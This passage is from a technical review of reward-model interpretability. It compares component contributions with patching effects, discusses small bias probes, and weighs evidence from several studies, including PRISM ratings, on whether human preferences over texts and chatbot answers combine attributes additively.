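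Nadaf suggests that ArmoRM's greater variation comes from its gated objectives. The analysis can't test this properly, because averaging the 19 directions leaves out the gate. In the earlier example, equal weights for helpfulness and safety give answer A a reward of 0.65 and answer B 0.70, but on the maths prompt the gated model scores A higher by 0.31. An averaged direction can therefore favour the response that the gated model scores lower, and some of the variation between pairs may come from using the average in place of the gated weights.

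### Contributions that don't predict effects

Nadaf compared the contributions with the causal effects of the swaps mentioned earlier, which give one component its output for the rejected response while the model scores the preferred one. All 64 components can then be ranked twice, by contribution and by effect. These are their Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

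| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest contributions came from the last three feed-forward components, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest effects, however, came from the feed-forward components of the first two layers, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the late components had almost no effect.

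The correlations use only three pairs per model, one from each category, while the contributions use 695. The correlations show that the two measures can disagree badly, but three pairs are too few to establish how often that happens.

Both measures can be right and still disagree. In a hypothetical model, an early component detects a correct calculation in the preferred response and writes 2 in a direction that $w$ ignores. It writes 0 for the rejected response. A later component reads this number and adds three times its value to the score, giving the preferred response a lead of 6. A backup component makes up any shortfall in the later component's contribution, but normally there is none.

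| Component | Contribution to the lead | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Early detector | 0 | 6 |
| Later component | 6 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the detector's output with 0 removes the whole lead, because everything after the detector depends on its output. Replacing the later component's output with 0 leaves the lead unchanged, because the backup compensates. Both measures are correct, but the contributions show which component writes to the score, while the effects show which one the lead depends on.

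Language models do compensate in this way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing early layers has a large total effect but almost no direct effect, while removing very late layers has only direct effects. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that ablation can underestimate a component's importance because later components adjust.

Nadaf uses the same argument to explain why the late feed-forward components had so little effect, but it can't explain the result for the last one. Only the final rescaling comes after that component, so no later component can compensate for its loss. If it contributed 5.60 points to the lead, replacing its output at the last token should normally change the reward noticeably.

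The patching procedure may be responsible. The two responses usually differ in length, and the library copies activations position by position until the shorter text ends. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation. Since the reward head reads only that token, patching the last layer has no effect. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives an activation from partway through the rejected response, which is not what the contributions compare. Patching early layers still has large effects because attention carries the altered activations forward to the last token.

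Position-by-position copying could also exaggerate the early effects. In the first layer, it inserts information about one word at the position of an unrelated word. An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average lead of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs, so the patch probably disrupts how the model processes the text instead of just removing the preference. Using pairs of equal length that differ in one word would avoid most of these problems. Until someone repeats the comparison with such pairs, the general warning against treating contributions as causes still applies, but the size of the disagreement is uncertain.

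### Concepts and biases from a handful of examples

Nadaf also added directions for six concepts, such as agreement and formality, to the hidden state and measured how the reward changed. Skywork's reward changed almost linearly, with slopes from 0.711 for hedging to 1.002 for agreement. Nadaf takes this as strong evidence that the model represents these concepts as directions, but by default the library adds the direction at the final layer, where the reward is already almost a linear function of the hidden state, so any direction would give a nearly straight line. Each slope is also between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept direction and $w$, so the slopes add almost no information beyond those cosines. The concept directions can also change with the examples used to find them.

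The tests for bias are even smaller, with one to three pairs each. In these tests, Skywork penalises formatting and confidence, ArmoRM rewards both, and both models strongly penalise flattery. Nadaf reports the results as Cohen's $d$, the average difference in reward divided by its standard deviation, and gets −5.82 for Skywork on flattery. With only two pairs, as in that test, $d$ can be this large simply because the two differences are similar. For example, drops of 1.0 and 1.3 points would give −5.4.

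Larger studies also disagree with some of these results. Bharadwaj and colleagues' models, trained on Skywork's own pairs, strongly preferred lists. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist. Nadaf, the library's only author, acknowledges that the small probe sets are for diagnosis and recommends at least 30 pairs per bias.

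### Looking for an interaction inside the model

Neither Nadaf nor Tanwar and Atanasova measured an attribute interaction, but the layer contributions could help to locate one. Take the four responses from the politeness example and let $c_i$ be component $i$'s contribution to each reward, divided by that response's own $\rho$. Because the contributions add up to the reward, the interaction does too:

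$$\sum_i \left[ c_i(\text{both}) - c_i(\text{detailed}) - c_i(\text{polite}) + c_i(\text{neither}) \right] = -0.7$$

If one feed-forward component accounted for most of the −0.7, researchers would know where the interaction enters the score, but an earlier component might still have computed it, as the toy model shows. To test this, they could patch earlier components one at a time and check which replacements bring the contrast close to zero while leaving the separate effects of detail and politeness intact.

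## Do attributes combine additively? Tests on human choices

An interaction inside a reward model may come from the model rather than from the people whose choices trained it. A reward model needs interaction terms only if those people combine attributes in a way a weighted sum can't reproduce. In the most direct test so far, adding interactions between attributes barely improved average accuracy. There is better evidence that the weight of a single attribute changes with the prompt.

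### How many interactions there could be

Decision theorists call a preference model $k$-additive if it has a term for every group of up to $k$ attributes. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, treat each option as the set $A$ of attributes it has, and write its utility as

$$f(A) = \sum_{S \subseteq A,\ 1 \le |S| \le k} u_S$$

With $k = 1$, this is the additive model. With $k = 2$, every pair of attributes also gets a term. The politeness example is 2-additive, with terms of 1 for detail, 0.5 for politeness and −0.7 for the pair.

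Their own example has four attributes, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a penalty of 10 when the first three occur together:

| Attributes present | Sum of the separate values | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | −4 |
| All four | 10 | 0 |

A reader might enjoy a reply with any two of a joke, an anecdote and a compliment, but not one with all three.

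Pairwise terms can't reproduce this order, whatever their values. In a 2-additive model, the utility of the first three attributes together has to be

$$f(12) + f(13) + f(23) - f(1) - f(2) - f(3)$$

This person prefers 12 to 1, 13 to 2, and 23 to 3, so the expression is positive. But the person ranks having all three attributes below having none, which has a utility of 0. The argument depends only on the order of the options, so rescaling the utilities can't remove the three-way interaction.

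Allowing for every possible interaction soon becomes impractical. The table counts the terms for Gilbert and colleagues' example, for a model with ArmoRM's 19 objectives, and for a list of 144 criteria:

| Attributes | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 19 | 19 | 190 | 1,159 | 524,287 |
| 144 | 144 | 10,440 | 497,784 | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ |

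Gilbert and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of terms that fits the observed choices. In their example, five terms are enough, one for each of the four attributes and one for the interaction among three of them. Their method also makes no prediction when the simplest models that fit the data predict different choices. Suppose we know only that someone ranks four single attributes, from best to worst, in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for attributes 1 to 4 fit that order and imply that attributes 1 and 4 together beat 2 and 3 together, by 6 to 5. Values of 1, 3, 4 and 5 also fit but imply the opposite, by 7 to 6. Choices between single attributes are therefore not enough to determine choices between combinations, even without interactions.

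The method requires the model to reproduce every observed choice. People sometimes choose inconsistently, and a single inconsistent choice could lead the model to include an interaction that doesn't exist. Gilbert and colleagues tested the method on synthetic preferences, so their work shows what interactions could look like but not how common they are.

### A direct test on stories, papers and code

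*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports a test on real decisions, using a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks, such as which stories readers upvoted, which papers a conference accepted and which code changes a project merged. For each task, the researchers used four automated methods to propose criteria that might predict the outcome. For stories, these included whether the prose reads aloud smoothly and whether small tensions keep the reader going. A language model then scored each text on every criterion.

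The researchers fitted increasingly flexible models to the same scores. A linear model gives each criterion one weight. An additive model with curves lets a criterion's effect level off or reverse, but still adds the effects together. Trees limited to two criteria at a time can represent any pairwise interaction, and deeper models can represent interactions among more criteria.

Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is chance. Adding pairwise interactions raised AUC by only 0.001 to 0.002. Random forests, small neural networks and other flexible models made no real difference either.

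But a Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained on the texts did better than any of these models on most tasks. These are some of its leads over the criteria, before any correction for confounding:

| Outcome | AUC of the criteria | Lead of the model trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of a paper | 0.673 | 0.194 |
| Story upvotes | 0.667 | 0.121 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.654 | 0.112 |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.754 | 0.066 |
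| Merged code changes | 0.676 | 0.046 |
| Joke upvotes | 0.716 | 0.025 |
| Rule changed after a public comment | 0.607 | 0.002 |

The text model could lead because it combines the listed criteria better or because it uses information not on the list. Suppose readers upvote only stories that are either funny and short or sad and long, and all four combinations of tone and length are equally common. A weighted sum of "funny" and "short" is no better than chance, but a model with pairwise terms predicts every upvote. If readers instead upvote stories with a twist and no criterion measures twists, pairwise terms won't help, but a model that reads the story may still do well. The results look like the second case.

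Another analysis supports this reading. The researchers tried to reconstruct the text model's scores from the criteria, but the reconstruction had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the originals. In their main analysis of story upvotes, adding the part of the scores they couldn't reconstruct to the criteria raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, 85% of the way to the text model's 0.792. If the reconstruction was only a weighted sum, the leftover part could contain interactions between listed criteria, but then the flexible models should have found at least some of them.

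The criteria model's shortfall also doesn't seem to come from different kinds of text needing different weights. In eight tasks, the researchers let the weights vary by fitting separate criteria models to identifiable subfields. For story upvotes, the text model's lead was 0.126 with separate criteria models and 0.124 with a single one.

### What the missing attributes might be

Some of the missing information has little to do with quality. For story upvotes, posting time and order predicted success with an AUC of 0.829, better than the text model. Correcting for timing reduced the text model's lead from 0.097 to 0.037, and comparing only stories posted at similar points in a thread reduced it by about 30%. The text model may therefore have learned to recognise stories written early, which had more time to collect votes.

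The rest may be fairly easy to put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how readers had voted, and the researchers trained Llama on the descriptions instead of the stories. With all the training data, this model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for Llama trained on the stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore captured 77% of the story-trained model's advantage over the criteria. In a sample of 40, a comic twist or subversion appeared in 41% of the descriptions of upvoted stories and 31% of the others.

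Adding the missing attributes to the list has been much harder. A language model proposed 16 or 17 new criteria per task, based on texts for which the existing criteria gave wrong predictions. Adding them did not improve predictions for stories, and placebo criteria written from random groups of texts did about as well as the new ones. There may be many missing attributes that each matter a little, or the language model may be unable to score them reliably.

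What looks like a missing attribute can also be an interaction between simpler attributes. A twist, for example, is a relation between a story's opening and its ending. A model of preferences could be additive with a single "twist" criterion but would need an interaction term if it scored openings and endings separately. The language model that scored the criteria read the whole text each time, so its scores may already reflect many such relations. The test therefore suggests that preferences are close to additive in high-level judgements about a text, but it is much weaker evidence about simpler properties such as word choice or length.

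### What an average can hide

A small gain in AUC doesn't mean that an interaction is unimportant where it occurs. Suppose that 0.4% of the unsuccessful texts have a disastrous combination of attributes, and that an additive model ranks each of them above half of the successful texts. An interaction term that moved them all to the bottom would improve the AUC by

$$0.004 \times 0.5 = 0.002$$

which is as large as the gains the researchers found. One unsuccessful text in 250 might not matter to a magazine editor. It would matter to the developer of a medical chatbot if the disastrous combination were a confident tone and a wrong dose. Three-way interactions are even easier to miss. If three attributes each appear independently in 10% of responses, all three appear together in only one response in a thousand.

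Noisy scores also hide interactions more than separate effects. If two criteria are uncorrelated and centred on zero, the reliability of their product is the product of their reliabilities. When the researchers reworded the scoring instructions, the typical criterion had a consistency of 0.84 for stories and 0.62 for conference papers. The product of two typical criteria would therefore have a reliability of about 0.71 for stories but only 0.38 for papers. These figures may be too high, because they measure the language model's agreement with itself, not with people.

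The decisions also differ from those used to train a reward model. Many of them combine the votes of a crowd, so if detail makes politeness more welcome to some readers and less welcome to others, the two interactions can cancel out. None of the tasks involves choosing between two chatbot answers to the same prompt.

### Ratings of chatbot answers

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, study such answers, using the ratings in PRISM. Their sample has 29,347 responses from 21 language models, rated from 1 to 100 by 1,396 people. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The researchers measured twelve features of every response and fitted

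$$s_{cj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_{cjk} + \mu_{m(j)} + \pi_{p(j)} + \varepsilon_{cj}$$

Here $s_{cj}$ is the rating of response $j$ in conversation $c$, and $x_{cjk}$ is its level of feature $k$. $\mu$ and $\pi$ account for which language model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The constant $\alpha_c$ plays the same role as $c(x)$ in a reward, so the weights $\beta_k$ are estimated only from differences between responses to the same prompt.

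The researchers then let some of the weights vary with the kind of conversation and the length of the prompt. The first column below gives each feature's weight across all conversations, in rating points per standard deviation. The second shows how the weight changed when participants discussed a controversial topic instead of a subject of their choice, and the third how it changed with each standard deviation of prompt length:

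| Feature | Overall weight | Controversial topic | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | +1.68 | +1.38 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 | −1.43 | No clear change |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | +1.18 | No clear change |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Words of caution | 0.05 | No clear change | +0.49 |

Length had the largest weight, and it mattered more for long prompts and controversial topics. People also minded refusals less on controversial topics. A gate like ArmoRM's can represent this kind of context dependence. These results don't show that length interacts with any other feature of the response.

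The weights are associations, so they don't show how editing a response would change its rating. A longer answer may get a better rating because it has more content. When participants later compared two answers from the same language model, length was worth only 1.84 points. The responses also came from late-2023 models with a cap on length. The median response was 57 words long, and about 13% of responses stopped mid-sentence. The preference for longer responses may not hold for responses that are already 1,000 words long.

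One of Chen and colleagues' prediction tests suggests that a weighted sum misses some effects. Gradient-boosted trees predicted which of two responses a participant had rated higher 0.76 percentage points more often than a linear model with the same inputs (95% interval 0.43 to 1.10). This gain is roughly four to eight times the AUC gain from pairwise interactions in the test on stories, papers and code. The two gains are comparable because AUC is also a rate of correctly ordered pairs. But the trees can also capture curved effects of a single attribute, such as a benefit of length that levels off. Chen and colleagues did not fit an additive model with curves, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from interactions.

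### Finding the features in preference data

Chen and colleagues chose their twelve features in advance, so any gap between their models and people's ratings could again come from features they left out. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead uses sparse autoencoders to find features in the preference data. Unlike SARM and SAFER, this method explains a dataset and doesn't need a reward model.

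An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, describes the steps. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder extracts features from those numbers. A selection step then keeps the features that predict which response people chose. One of the resulting concepts is that a response has several paragraphs with headers.

The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A reward model might give headers a weight near zero because people chose the response with headers half the time, which would be evidence about people. It might also do so because the paired responses never differed in headers, in which case the weight would only reflect how the dataset was built.

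In the earlier version, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. Movva and colleagues extended the analysis to seven datasets and again found that a small number of features carried most of the predictive signal. If that holds, a short list of features may leave out less for chatbot answers than for stories or papers. These results don't test additivity, because the remaining signal could come from rarer features or from interactions.

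Features that predict choices in one dataset may not do so in another. For example, an analysis that pooled HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs could give refusals a weight near zero, because annotators often preferred refusals in the harmlessness pairs but not in the helpfulness pairs. Fitting a separate weight for each set would reveal the conflict without adding interaction terms between attributes.

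### What people say they want

A simpler approach is to ask people which attributes matter to them. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of seven attributes from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factuality 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2.

These priorities poorly predicted what people rewarded. Chen and colleagues matched each attribute with a feature they could compute, such as words of caution for safety. When someone rated an attribute one standard deviation more important relative to the others, the weight of its matching feature was higher by 0.09 rating points on average, which was not distinguishable from zero. Using the stated priorities to adjust each person's feature weights changed the share of response pairs ordered correctly by −0.23 percentage points (95% interval −0.45 to 0.00), from a baseline of 65.8%.

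Part of the problem is that the computed features measured the attributes poorly. Words of caution had almost no association with how safe people thought a response was, nor did numbers and names with how factual it seemed, though longer responses did seem more factual. Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, the average of other participants' opinions of the language model that wrote the response. With this measure, the corresponding figure rose from 0.09 to 0.93. People who cared more about factuality, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others considered factual. Pairing each priority with the wrong attribute removed the effect. Even so, applying the stated priorities to these opinions improved the ordering of responses by only 0.02 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

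A decomposition based on computed features can therefore wrongly suggest that people don't reward what they say they value, because the features fail to measure it. The better measure also has a weakness, because opinions of the 21 language models were very similar across attributes, with an average correlation of 0.92.

Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The pattern held for requests from earlier conversations alone. Using this feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 points (0.02 to 0.24), the largest gain from any kind of personal information.

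People differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But each person's weight also varied between conversations, with the same standard deviation. With a median of six conversations per person, estimates from two halves of someone's conversations were almost uncorrelated. Low-rank methods may therefore fail to find personal preferences in PRISM even though they exist.

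People's own explanations seem to help more when they concern particular choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to propose reasons for choosing each of two options, and grouped the reasons into ten named dimensions. They found a direction for each dimension in the hidden states of a frozen text encoder. After each choice, participants saw what the preference model had inferred from it, for example that they value privacy, and could correct the inference. Training then pulled the person's weights towards the corrected values.

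Two preregistered experiments tested this, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. The model predicted new choices better when restricted to the named dimensions than when restricted to random directions, and participants' corrections improved its predictions further. The corrections probably help because they concern the same dimensions the model uses, whereas PRISM's general priorities first have to be matched to measurable features.

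The model in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments is a weighted sum of the ten dimensions, so it can represent that someone values privacy, but not that they value it only when nobody else would be harmed. Adding pairwise terms would increase the number of weights to estimate for each person from ten to 55. A few dozen choices wouldn't be enough to estimate them all, but researchers could ask participants directly about the combinations that seem most likely to matter.
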